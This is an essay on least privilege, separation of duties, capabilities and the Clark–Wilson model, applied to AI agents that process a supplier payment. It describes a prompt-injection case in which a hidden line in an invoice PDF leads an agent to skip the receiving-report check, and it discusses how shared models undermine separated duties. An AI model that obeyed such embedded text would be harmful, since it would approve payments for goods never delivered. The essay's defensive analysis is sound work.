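# Separation of Duties and Least Privilege as a Model for the Authority of AI Agents

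## What least privilege and separation of duties require

Least privilege and separation of duties are two rules for limiting what any one person or program can do inside an organization. Least privilege gives each person or program only the permissions its current task requires. Separation of duties splits a sensitive task so that no one person or program can complete it alone. Bookkeepers and bankers used forms of both long before computers, and computer scientists added them to the theory of secure systems in the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers now apply them to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools such as files, commands and payment systems. An ordinary supplier payment shows how the rules work and where they stop working.

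### One payment, four jobs

For example, a firm might buy 200 water filters from a supplier for $12,000. A buyer places the order. A storekeeper counts the boxes when they arrive and signs a receiving report. An invoice clerk checks the quantity, price and terms on the supplier's invoice against the order, and the quantity against the receiving report. Accountants call this a three-way match. A treasurer then releases the money. AGA's *Procurement and Payables/Disbursements* (2015), a checklist from a US association of government accountants, includes the same comparisons and adds that the invoice clerk should get the order and the receiving report directly from the departments that issued them. A copy that came through the buyer could have been altered.

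Suppose one of the four is dishonest and holds a single job. The buyer can order from a friend's company at double the going price. The match will not stop this, because the order and the invoice show the same inflated price, so AGA also recommends competitive bidding and price reviews by someone outside the purchasing department. The storekeeper can sign for 200 filters and take 20 home, but cannot start a payment. The invoice clerk can approve a bill for goods that never came, but the treasurer, who should have the supporting documents before signing, may notice that there is no receiving report. The treasurer can send the money somewhere else, but the supplier will soon complain that it hasn't been paid. Theft is possible in each job, but the thief needs a partner outside the firm or leaves a trace in records that someone else controls.

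Someone who holds two of these jobs can sometimes commit fraud alone, depending on which two. A buyer who is also the storekeeper can register a company with a letterhead and a bank account, order 200 filters from it, sign for a delivery that never happened and post the invoice. The invoice clerk finds three documents that agree, and the treasurer sees a complete file and pays, though both have done their jobs properly. The clerk's one remaining defence, which AGA lists, is to check that a new supplier exists. AccountingScholar, a teaching site, gives fictitious purchases as a reason for keeping purchasing apart from requisition and receiving. Someone who combines matching with release is in a weaker position, because they can pay an invoice with no order behind it, but the order will be missing from the purchasing department's files.

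An employee who holds all four jobs writes every document that could be used to contradict her. The firm then depends on checks outside those jobs, such as a stock count or having someone else compare the ledger with the bank statement.

Separating these duties also catches some honest mistakes. If the supplier ships 180 filters and bills for 200, a storekeeper who counts the boxes writes 180 and the match fails. A single person doing every job remembers ordering 200 and may well write 200. But if a buyer types 2,000 by accident, the firm will get 2,000 filters and an invoice for 2,000, and the match will pass because it tests whether the documents agree with the order, not whether the order made sense. Only someone who knows how many filters the firm needs will catch that mistake.

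### What accountants and banks separate

AGA's general premise is that no individual or small group should be able to "initiate, approve, undertake, and review the same action". It sorts the work into four functions for different people to perform:

- authorization, which covers starting and approving transactions;
- custody, which is physical possession or control of the goods or money;
- record-keeping, usually by entering data into a computer system;
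- reconciliation, which means comparing the records with what is actually there, at regular intervals, and resolving the differences.

The four jobs in the filter purchase do not match these functions one to one. The buyer and the treasurer both authorize something. The storekeeper has custody of the filters. The treasurer comes close to having custody of the cash, so AGA splits that job further. It says that whoever prepares a cheque should neither sign it nor reconcile the account, and that the signed cheque should go straight to the mail room, out of reach of the people who requested it. The invoice clerk keeps records and makes a check before payment, but reconciliation in AGA's sense comes after payment and really needs a fifth person.

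The main reason to separate custody of assets from record-keeping is to prevent concealment. A storekeeper who also runs the stock ledger can take 20 filters and hide the theft by writing them off. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Control and Mitigation* (2012), part of its rulebook for banks, warns that conflicting duties without a second control may let people hide losses, errors or inappropriate actions. In an example from the Washington State Auditor's Office's *Segregation of Duties Handbook*, one employee handles customers' cash but cannot access the ledger or move funds between accounts, and his three colleagues have no access to customer payments.

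These controls also differ in when they act. The 2024 draft of the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an unwanted event, from detective controls, which find it afterwards so that someone can correct it. The final version, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), puts preventive controls first. In the filter purchase, the treasurer's refusal to sign is preventive and the bank reconciliation is detective. If the shell company has emptied its account by the end of the month, the reconciliation will show what the firm lost but may do little to help recover it.

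AGA gives two reasons why separating duties works. Fraud then requires collusion, and most people hesitate to ask others for help with wrongdoing. When different people handle different parts of a transaction, they are also more likely to find innocent errors. AGA offers no figures for either claim, and the hesitation, though plausible, is a claim about human psychology. GAO is more guarded, saying in its draft that separation reduces the risk that managers override the controls but cannot absolutely prevent it, because employees may act together. An employee can also collude with an outsider. If the storekeeper signs for 200 filters when the van held 180, and shares the difference with the supplier, the firm pays for 20 filters it never got even though its four-way division of duties is intact.

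Banks have a simpler version, the maker-checker rule. One employee, the maker, enters a transaction, and a different employee, the checker, must approve it before it takes effect. Bankers also call this the four-eyes principle, though they sometimes use that term more broadly. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article (2): Internal Control Framework* uses it to cover segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. A checker is weaker than a storekeeper in one respect, because the storekeeper reports what came off the van, which nobody else knows. A checker who only rereads the maker's screen can catch a wrong digit but cannot tell that the van never came.

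The rule also has to cover more than payments. The City of College Station, Texas, reported in *Segregation of Duties within ERP Role-Based Access*, an audit of its finance software, that some employees could enter and approve their own changes to supplier records, including bank details. An employee with that ability could redirect the $12,000 without doing any of the four jobs. The auditors suggested removing approvers' ability to edit, but acknowledged that such changes might make staff less efficient. An office of three people may not have enough staff to separate every duty, and GAO's draft has managers design other controls for such cases.

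### Where the practice came from

Separation of duties is an old practice, though the evidence for the oldest cases is thin. Willard Stone, writing on the history of auditing, describes Egyptian storehouses where one scribe recorded on papyrus the amount that came in while another checked the emptying of the containers on the roof. *Internal controls in the Talmud* (Fonfeder, Holtzman and Maccarrone, 2003) gives a fuller account of the Jerusalem Temple, drawn from the Jewish legal tradition. A visitor who needed wine, flour or oil for an offering paid an officer called Yochanan and got a receipt. A second officer, Achiyah, handed over the goods in another chamber in exchange for the receipt. In the evening the two men met and compared the coins with the receipts, and Yochanan made up any shortage from his own pocket. Five office-holders, from the treasurer up to the king, each sealed the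 treasury chamber and inspected his own seal when it was opened. Scholars recorded these traditions from the third century CE onwards, long after the Temple's destruction in 70 CE, so they are better evidence of what those scholars thought proper than of daily practice. Fonfeder and colleagues stress that the controls were partly meant to protect honest officers from suspicion.

Checks also lapse over time. The Bank of England opened in 1694 with 17 staff and had more than three hundred clerks by the 1780s. Murphy (2015), in *Inspection and efficiency at the eighteenth-century Bank of England*, describes how three directors inspected the Bank in 1783 and 1784, soon after a clerk, Charles Clutterbuck, had forged banknotes worth £5,930. The inspectors found that clerks still had the same opportunity every day, "for in fact there is no effectual check on the Clerks". Lax management of keys let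 junior staff, or staff working alone, into sensitive areas. In one office, countersigning of the day books had lapsed until a clerk heard that the inspectors had suggested it elsewhere and revived it. Most senior men went home at about half past three and left the rest of the day's work to juniors.

Professional definitions came much later. Hay (1993), in *Internal control*, traces them to 1936, when the American Institute of Accountants defined "internal check and control" as the methods a company adopts to safeguard its cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of its bookkeeping. Expert witnesses testified that the definition recorded what accountants already accepted. In 1998 the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, issued fourteen principles for judging banks' internal controls. Computer scientists had already taken up the ideas. Jerome Saltzer and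 Michael Schroeder included least privilege among eight design principles for secure systems in 1975, and David Clark and David Wilson built a model of commercial security around separation of duty in 1987. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge teaching page, illustrates their idea with a stockroom where the person who enters new stock may not also check stock out, because that person could adjust both entries.

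### Permissions, authority and the difference between the two rules

Computer security needs more exact terms than a job description supplies. A principal is a person, program or AI agent to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. A permission is a right to perform a given operation on a given object, such as creating an order in the purchasing system. Authority is wider. It takes in everything a principal can bring about, whether through its own permissions or by getting other principals to act. The storekeeper's boss may have no login to the receiving system at all and still get a false report into it, by telling the storekeeper to sign. AGA guards against a case of this kind: whoever approves spending should not supervise the staff who enter it. (When accountants speak of a manager's "authority" to approve an invoice, they mean what these terms call a permission.)

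Permissions are much easier to inspect than authority. The Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, reviewed staff system access for 13 possible conflicts of duties, covering about 54 agencies in most quarters of one fiscal year. A review like that will find a buyer who can also confirm deliveries, but it will not find a boss who has authority over both the buyer and the person who confirms deliveries.

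Least privilege means that each principal holds only the permissions its current task requires, and separation of duties means that at least two principals must take part in a sensitive task. The two rules often support each other, but a firm can satisfy either one while breaking the other. GAO's draft, for example, treats limiting users to the functions that match their responsibilities as support for segregation of duties.

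If a clerk's job is to place orders under $15,000 and confirm deliveries, giving her only those two permissions satisfies least privilege. Yet she can carry out the whole shell-company fraud without an accomplice inside the firm. If an invoice clerk and a treasurer must both approve every payment, the payment is properly separated, and neither can pay the shell company alone through the normal procedure. But if each also has administrator rights over the whole finance system, either can read the payroll or change any supplier's bank details, and so can a thief who steals either one's password. Such broad rights may also undo the separation, if an administrator can create a second user account and approve her own payment from it.

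### The same payment with AI agents

AI agents could do these four jobs. A language model is a program that has been trained on a very large body of text and produces text in response to the text it receives. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions the model calls by writing out a request, for instance to read a mailbox, create an order or pay an account. Ordinary software executes the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. A buying agent calls the order tool when stock is low. A receiving agent reads the warehouse scanner's log and files a report, an invoice agent opens the supplier's PDF and runs the match, and a payment agent instructs the bank.

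Both rules allow this. Each agent can be a principal with its own login and a short list of permissions, and the payment software can block payment until the order, the report and the match are all on file.

However, the model receives the supplier's invoice as text alongside its instructions. Suppose a line in small type at the foot of the PDF states that head office has already confirmed the delivery and that no receiving report is necessary. A human clerk might also be fooled, but an AI agent may treat the line as an instruction and mark the invoice as matched. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an AI agent wrongly follows text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction.

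If only the invoice agent is misled, the separation of duties works, because the payment agent finds no receiving report and stops. But if the payment agent reads the same PDF, has some discretion over exceptions, and runs on the same model, the sentence that misled the invoice agent may well mislead it too. AGA counts on a person's reluctance to ask a colleague to help with a theft, which offers no protection here because neither agent has to recruit the other. Innocent errors raise a similar doubt. Two clerks will not often misread the same smudged figure in the same way, but it is less clear that two copies of one model will differ.

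Other weaknesses come from how the agents are set up rather than how the models behave. The payment system treats four agents that share one login as a single principal. An invoice agent that relies on the buying agent's account of what arrived, instead of fetching the receiving report itself, has no independent record to check that account against. An agent whose messages the others obey has authority over their jobs, just as the storekeeper's boss did.

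The division protected the firm, to the extent that it did, because the jobs were held by different people who knew different things, and most of them would have been unwilling to join in a theft. Giving the same four jobs to AI agents does not establish that the same is true of the agents, so we need to determine what must be true of them for the division to protect anyone.

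## Saltzer and Schroeder's principles and the reach of a permission

Some requirements are the same whether people or AI agents hold the four jobs. If the finance software lets the buyer's login file a receiving report, the firm is exposed in either case. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes what software must do to limit each user's permissions. It is about computers that many people share, such as an airline's reservation system, where a booking clerk may cancel the seat of a passenger whose name he knows but may not print the whole passenger list.

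By the time Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems and had succeeded each time. A secure system also has to prevent every unauthorized use, so proving it secure requires having thought of every threat. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. They regarded these as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be fine, but someone should look at it again.

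### The eight principles

Six of the eight need only a sentence each at this point:

- **Economy of mechanism:** keep the design small and simple, because normal use won't reveal an unwanted way in and someone will have to find it by reading the code.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** refuse access unless a rule permits it.
- **Complete mediation:** check every access to every object.
- **Open design:** rely on keys and passwords, which are easier to protect than the secret of how the system works.
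- **Least common mechanism:** share as little machinery between users as possible, since shared machinery can leak information from one to another and a mistake in it can harm them all.
- **Psychological acceptability:** make the controls easy enough that people use them correctly as a matter of routine.

The seventh principle is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as using "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces unintended interactions between privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to examine after something goes wrong. If $12,000 leaves the firm's account by mistake and only three of its forty programs can instruct the bank, investigators need to examine only those three. Privileges should fit the task rather than the person, so Saltzer and Schroeder suggest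 that someone responsible for very valuable data log in as a different principal, without access to that data, when doing unrelated work. Least privilege doesn't remove a program's bugs, and the programmer Daniel Bernstein later criticized it for this.

The principle of separation of privilege is that a lock needing two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock needing one. Saltzer and Schroeder credit this observation to R. Needham, who made it in 1973. Once the lock is shut, different people, programs or organizations can each hold one key, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the command. They also imagine a database that changes only when a whole committee agrees, which would need a principal that no member can use alone.

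Separation of privilege is close to separation of duties, and Smith (2012), in *Security Design Principles*, a review of how the 1975 list has aged, treats the two as different names for one idea. But separation of privilege only requires two keys, while separation of duties also requires that different people hold them. A bank customer holds both her card and its PIN. Requiring both protects her if she loses the card, but it doesn't stop her from emptying the account by herself, nor is it meant to. A firm whose payment software requires two approvals, from two logins that both belong to the treasurer, has separation of privilege without separation of duties.

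### Why the checks and the defaults come first

Least privilege and separation of privilege both depend on the software enforcing its own rules. Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults are meant to ensure that it does.

Saltzer and Schroeder extend complete mediation beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Without this, anyone who can run a maintenance script that writes directly to the table of outgoing payments can bypass the two approvals required on the payment screen. Complete mediation also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, since software that can't tell the invoice clerk from the treasurer will accept both approvals from either. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the software checked a clerk's permission at nine and the firm withdraws it at noon,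 she can keep using it until the software checks again.

The default matters because a list of what a job needs restricts nothing unless the software refuses everything else. If the software instead permits whatever no rule forbids, a new file of supplier bank details will be open to everyone until somebody adds a rule to protect it. Mistakes are also usually easier to notice when the software refuses by default. An error in a rule that grants access usually locks out somebody entitled to it, who complains, and the firm fixes the rule. When access is open by default, an error in a rule that denies it lets in somebody who should have stayed out, and normal use may never reveal the problem.

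Smith calls complete mediation sensible but obsolete. An email today passes through a packet filter, a virus check and a spam check, perhaps on different machines, and none of them makes the whole decision. This describes modern networks fairly, but it is an argument against having a single checkpoint more than against checking every route. The firm can spread its payment checks over three programs, as long as no route to the bank avoids them.

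### Access lists and capabilities

The software also needs a record of who may do what. At any moment such a record amounts to a table. For the filter purchase it might look like this:

| | Orders | Receiving reports | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | write | none | none |
| Storekeeper | none | write | none |
| Invoice clerk | read | read | none |
| Treasurer | read | read | write |

A system can store the table of permissions by column or by row. An access control list is a column. Each file has a list of the principals who may use it, and the system checks the list for the requester's name. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to a shop assistant with a list of credit customers. A capability is one entry in a row, which the principal holds as an unforgeable ticket. The system checks whether the ticket is valid for the file, not who presents it, just as a lock opens for anyone with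 the right key.

The two designs differ in how easily a permission can be withdrawn. With a list, an administrator can shut out the buyer by deleting one name. With tickets, the buyer may already have given copies to others, and the owner of the file would have to search the whole system to find them. Saltzer and Schroeder describe several remedies, including a mark that forbids copying and a counter that limits how many hands a ticket may pass through. In another, proposed by Redell, the ticket leads to an intermediate object that the owner can destroy.

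Access control lists also have a weakness, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) describe in *Capability Myths Demolished*. A list has to name its principals, so administrators keep the set of names small and stable, typically one for each human account. Every program a person starts, even a card game, then runs with all of that person's permissions and can delete her files. Capability systems can treat each running program as a separate holder of permissions, which suits least privilege far better. Miller and his co-authors, who advocated capabilities, wrote that they knew of no list-based system this fine-grained, but they were describing the systems of 2003. They also point to a difference in the design itself. In a list system, a file's name carries no permission, and anyone can type the name of a file they are not allowed to open. A capability identifies the file and carries the permission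 to use it, and the two cannot be separated.

### The confused deputy

The best-known case of a name and a permission coming apart happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed. It went as follows:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX.
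2. The compiler recorded which language features people used in a file called STAT, in the same directory. To make this possible, the company gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX.
3. Anyone running the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output.
4. SYSX held the company's billing records as well, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it as the file for the debugging output.
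5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults would not have helped, because the operating system had checked the access and an explicit rule had allowed it. Least privilege would have helped only in part. The compiler needed to write only STAT but had permission for the whole directory, so a narrower permission would have protected BILL. But the user could still have named STAT as the output file, and the compiler would have overwritten its own statistics, as Hardy warns anyone attempting a fix.

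The obvious repairs to the compiler were no better. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program choose between its own permission and its user's. Some applications soon needed more than two, and there were permissions for things other than files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

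In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler was a deputy with two masters. It had one permission from the company and another from the user, and when it requested a file, it had no way to indicate which permission it was using.

His solution is for the user to send a capability instead of a file name. The compiler is given a capability for STAT when it is installed and uses it to write statistics. It writes debugging output using whatever capability the user supplies. A user who may not write to BILL has no capability for that file and so cannot send one, and the file's name alone doesn't grant access. The compiler doesn't need to inspect file names or know which files are sensitive.

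This can be done on ordinary Unix. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, gives a version in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file and hands the open file to the compiler. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, makes the same comparison with two standard Unix commands that can both copy a file. The command `cp` receives two file names, so it must already have permission to read and write any file the user might name. When a user copies with `cat`, the user's shell opens both files first and hands them over. `cat` therefore needs only permission to read one file and write the other, although in practice Unix runs both commands with all the user's permissions.

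Passing the permission with the request removes the fault when the request concerns which object to use. It doesn't help when the deputy uses the right object but the requester has misled it about what to do there. If the compiler's job had included entering charges in BILL on a user's word, a user could still have lied about them. Prompt injection, which can turn an AI agent into a confused deputy, can mislead the agent about either the object or the action.

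### Permission and authority

The compiler's users had no permission to write to BILL, but one of them did so through the compiler. Miller's thesis builds on this difference between permission and authority.

Suppose A has no permission to write to the ledger, but program B does and adds any line A sends it. A's cell in the permission table is empty, yet A can add any line to the ledger through B. Now suppose someone rewrites B to accept only lines that quote a valid order number and an amount under $500. This change considerably reduces A's authority but leaves the table the same. To find out what A can bring about, we have to know what B does with A's messages.

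That makes authority hard to measure. Miller considers it intractable to calculate exactly which effects will occur, because they depend on the behaviour of every program involved. An analyst can instead calculate a larger set that is certain to contain them. The crudest way is to assume that everyone will do anything their permissions allow, including passing those permissions on. The arrangement is safe if A can't reach the ledger even on that assumption. Otherwise it may still be safe, but the analyst has to look at what B actually does to get a more precise answer.

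Miller finds it unclear whether least privilege should mean least permission or least authority, and thinks the difference is enormous. Saltzer and Schroeder were aware of the problem. They concentrated on direct access to data, though they saw no reason in principle to treat indirect access differently, and they called this focus perhaps the chief defect of their approach. Miller defined permission and authority informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions.

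Capabilities also restrict how permissions spread. In Miller's model, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has access to both, so two groups with no link between them can't create one. Alice can also give Bob less access than she has. Instead of her own capability for Carol, she gives him a capability for a small program that forwards his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. The program can also be written to forward only certain kinds of message. If Bob passes his capability for the program to Ted, Ted gets no more access than Bob had, and switching off the program cuts off both.

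A treasurer could use this to give a payment agent a forwarder that can pay one supplier up to $12,000 until Friday. The payment agent could give a second agent a forwarder with a $2,000 limit, but not one with a $20,000 limit. Each delegation can narrow the permission or leave it unchanged.

But this rule applies to each delegation separately, not to all the permissions one principal collects. If an agent receives a narrow permission to place orders from the buyer and a narrow permission to confirm deliveries from the storekeeper, it holds two jobs that the firm meant to keep apart, even though neither person passed on more than they had. The firm also needs a rule about which permissions one principal may hold together.

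Forwarders also make permissions harder to audit. Miller discusses a proposal to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to access Carol. Bob would not appear on it, because his permission is for the forwarder. Alice was right to limit Bob's access, but doing so would make the officer's list misleading.

### Whether a principal could ever gain a right

Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether a user called O'Hara could access file X in any way. To answer, one has to check whether O'Hara has permission now, whether he can change the permissions on X, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether some procedure could always answer such questions.

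Their model is the table of rights and a fixed set of commands for changing it. A command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a series of basic operations. The six basic operations are adding a right, removing a right, creating or destroying a subject (a row), and creating or destroying an object (a column). Subjects count as objects, so they have columns too. A typical command is "if A owns the file, add *read* to B's cell for that file". The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting table, could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it. The answer is often trivially yes, because an owner can usually give others access to a file. To make the question useful, the analyst first removes the trusted people from the table and asks what the rest could do.

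Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this question for every system and every starting table. The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealized computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols and changing its internal state according to fixed rules. They showed how to build a copy of any such machine inside a table of rights:

- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order.
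- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. So does the machine's current state, which is held by the subject where the machine is reading.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command that removes some of these rights and adds others. When the machine reaches the end of the tape used so far, the command also creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the machine's final state then appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can predict this for every machine, so no procedure can predict for every system whether a right will leak. Designing a separate test for each system does not help either, because Harrison and colleagues also showed that, for at least one set of commands, no test works on every starting table.

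The question does become decidable under certain restrictions, such as allowing each command only one basic operation. Harrison and colleagues calculated that the shortest sequence that leads to a leak then has at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands, where *g* is the number of kinds of right, *s* the number of subjects and *o* the number of objects. The purchasing table has two kinds of right, four subjects and seven objects (the four principals and three sets of files), so the limit is 2 × 5 × 8 + 1 = 81, and a program can in principle try every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the proof of how hard this case is, and supplied a corrected proof. The restriction is too severe for most purposes, since creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

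Another restriction is to forbid the creation of new subjects and objects. The table then has a fixed size and a finite number of possible states, so a procedure exists, though its running time probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. A third approach is to choose a specific, simpler set of rules. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one in the same year for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the system, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a security textbook. The problem remains undecidable if only the removal of rights is forbidden, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a Purdue University lecture on this work.

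The theorem rules out a single method that works for every system. People can still show that a particular system is safe, and Harrison and colleagues say that the theorem should not discourage them from trying. But designers who want to know whether their system is safe have to keep the rules for changing permissions simple. A firm with four agents and a fixed table of permissions can check its system easily, but if agents can start new agents and grant them permissions under elaborate rules, the firm may have built a system that no one can analyse.

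Even a favourable answer covers only permissions. It may establish that A will never hold the right to write to the ledger, even though B writes whatever A sends. The model can represent indirect access only if the analyst knows about the route and adds it, as Harrison and colleagues do with a command for indirect reading.

### When nobody knows the job in advance

Least privilege assumes that someone can say which permissions are necessary "to complete the job". For some jobs, these are easy to list. Copying a file takes permission to read one file and write another, and matching an invoice takes three documents and one approval.

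But suppose the firm asks an employee, or an AI agent, to find out why filters have become more expensive and to fix the problem. The job might require last year's invoices, the supplier's contract, or permission to cancel a standing order and place a new one. Which of these it requires depends on what the first few documents show, so nobody can write the minimal list of permissions until the work is nearly done.

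An administrator could grant everything the job might conceivably need, which the principle of least privilege was meant to prevent, or she could grant very little and add permissions on request. Saltzer and Schroeder considered provisions for changing permissions at least as important as the initial settings, and they described checks on such changes, including a log entry, a day's delay and the agreement of a second principal. These checks slow the growth of permissions, but whoever approves a request still has to judge whether the job requires it, often knowing less about the job than the requester.

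Passing permissions with the request doesn't avoid this either. It works for `cat` because the user has already decided which two files to copy, which determines the permissions to hand over. In an open-ended task, the user leaves that decision to the agent, so the choice of a file no longer shows that the user wanted the agent to have access to it.

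## The Clark–Wilson model and the formal theory of separation of duties

Least privilege limits permissions to what a job requires, but it doesn't determine which jobs one person may combine. David Clark, of MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, addressed that question in a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military computer security. They turned existing accounting practice into nine rules, some for the computer to enforce and some for people to check. Later researchers worked out how to apply such rules to a single invoice and how many people would have to collude to commit fraud under a given rule. They also found that separating duties too strictly can leave a firm unable to pay a supplier.

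### Why secrecy rules don't protect the books

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense rated computer systems against criteria known as the Orange Book. The higher ratings required a scheme of labels, which *Security within Financial Information Systems* (de Koning, 1995) describes from an auditor's point of view. Every document has a label such as "confidential" or "secret", and every user has a clearance. A user may read a document if her clearance is at least as high as its label, and may write to it if her clearance is no higher than its label. Someone with a secret clearance therefore can't copy a secret file into a confidential one, where users with a lower clearance could read it.

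Suppose the firm that buys water filters labels its ledger secret and clears the invoice clerk for confidential. She can't read the ledger, but the rule lets her write to it, because writing upwards leaks nothing. A colleague with a secret clearance can read the ledger and change any figure in it. The labels don't stop either of them from recording a debt to a shell company.

Clark and Wilson noticed that the security packages most businesses used earned only the Orange Book's lower ratings, and concluded that businesses needed something different. A firm may want to keep its prices private, but it usually cares more that its records are accurate. Their model therefore specifies which programs may change a file and who may run those programs, whereas the military rules specify who may read or write the file.

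Clark and Wilson rely on two mechanisms. The well-formed transaction keeps the records consistent with one another. When the firm pays $12,000, its bank balance and its debt to the supplier must both fall by $12,000, and if the computer fails halfway through, neither may change. Separation of duties keeps the records consistent with the real world. A computer can compare an invoice with a receiving report, but it can't check whether the goods arrived, so Clark and Wilson split the purchase into parts and have a different person carry out each one. (De Koning expected scanners and similar devices to let computers record more events directly.) The firm needs both mechanisms because the books can balance even when a buyer has recorded a delivery that never happened.

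### Data, procedures and an argument by induction

The model has four components:

- A **constrained data item** is any record that the rules protect. The firm's would include its orders, receiving reports, stock file, supplier list and ledger.
- An **unconstrained data item** is anything else, such as the PDF invoice in the supplier's email or whatever a clerk types at a keyboard.
- An **integrity verification procedure** checks that the constrained items are in a valid state, for instance that the unpaid invoices add up to the total the ledger says the firm owes.
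- A **transformation procedure** is a program with permission to change constrained items. It has to carry out a well-formed transaction, so that valid records are still valid when it finishes.

Clark and Wilson argue for the model by induction. A verification procedure establishes that the records are valid at the start. Only transformation procedures can change the records, and each of these turns valid records into valid records, so the records must remain valid after any number of transactions.

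### The nine rules applied to a supplier payment

People have to judge whether a system meets the five certification rules, C1 to C5, because the answers depend on what the firm's programs do. The computer can apply the four enforcement rules, E1 to E4, without knowing anything about the firm's business. Certification is generally much harder than enforcement, so one aim of the design was to leave as little as possible to certification, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989). The report collects the results of an October 1987 workshop where 38 researchers, system designers, security managers and consultants met to test the model.

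Rule C1 requires the verification procedures to establish that the records are valid when the procedures run. De Koning lists equations that an auditor can use for this. For example, recorded purchases should equal the increase in what the firm owes its suppliers, and payments to suppliers should equal the money leaving the bank account. In a working business the books are rarely in balance at any instant, because some filters have arrived and their invoice hasn't. The workshop proposed using a series of snapshots. The auditor lists the items that don't balance in one snapshot and checks which of them clear in later snapshots, and any that never clear need an explanation.

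Under rule C2, someone must certify that each transformation procedure preserves validity, and must list the data it may work on. For the program that releases payments, the certifier would check that it lowers the bank balance and the debt by the same amount and marks the invoice as paid, so that nobody can pay it twice. Under rule E1, the computer enforces the list. Only transformation procedures may change constrained items, and each may work on only its listed data.

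De Koning uses the example of a storekeeper to show why E1 matters. The storekeeper has to update the stock file when goods arrive, but the firm also uses that file to check on him, so he may change it only through a program that compares his entry with the purchase order and prepares a control list for someone else to read. Editors, query tools and upload functions can all bypass the program, so the firm has to block those routes too.

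#### Triples

Rule E2 adds the user. The computer keeps a list of triples, each consisting of a user, a procedure and the data that the procedure may use on that user's behalf, and it refuses any action that no triple covers. For the filter purchase the list might be:

| User | Procedure | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Place order | Supplier list, orders |
| Storekeeper | File receiving report | Orders, receiving reports, stock file |
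| Invoice clerk | Match invoice | Orders, receiving reports, invoices |
| Treasurer | Release payment | Invoices, supplier list, ledger |

The triple shows that the storekeeper may write to the stock file only by filing a receiving report, whereas an ordinary table of permissions would show just that he may write to it.

Triples also limit the harm a confused deputy can do. At Tymshare, a sensible triple would have let the compiler, when run by a user, open only the statistics file and that user's own files. The system would therefore have refused to open the billing records. The statistics file would still have been at risk, because the triple would have allowed access to it.

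The question still matters in practice because the usual way to enforce E1 turns each procedure into a deputy. De Koning describes a feature of IBM's AS/400 computers that lets a program run with the permissions of its owner instead of those of the person who started it. Unix has a similar feature. The storekeeper then has no direct access to the stock file, but the program he runs does. De Koning warns that the owner's permissions may remain in force outside the program.

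Rule C3 requires someone to certify that the list of triples separates duties properly. A reviewer would reject a list that let the buyer both place orders and file receiving reports. Rule E3 requires the computer to authenticate each user who tries to run a procedure.

#### The log and the untrusted invoice

Rule C4 requires every transformation procedure to write enough information to a log for someone to reconstruct what it did. The log is a constrained item, and procedures may only append to it. A treasurer can add a correction to a payment but can't delete the original entry. The log serves as a detective control by recording which login placed the order and which one confirmed the delivery. The information needed depends on who or what made the decision. If an AI agent matched the invoice, the log would have to include the text the agent read, or an investigator couldn't tell an ordinary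 matching error from a prompt injection.

Rule C5 covers data from outside the system. A procedure that takes an unconstrained item as input must either turn it into a valid constrained item or reject it, whatever the input contains. For example, a program that accepts invoices through a form with six fields can reject any invoice that fails checks such as whether the supplier number exists and whether the quantity is a positive whole number. A certifier can go through those checks one by one. The certificate covers only the form of the data, so a well-formed invoice for filters that never arrived will pass.

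C5 is demanding because it applies "whatever the input contains". A language model that reads the supplier's PDF and then updates the invoice file is a transformation procedure with untrusted input, and nobody knows how to show that it will do something valid with every possible text. The firm could instead treat the model's output as unconstrained too, and pass it to an ordinary program that someone can certify. That program would catch an impossible quantity but not a plausible false claim that the model had copied from the PDF.

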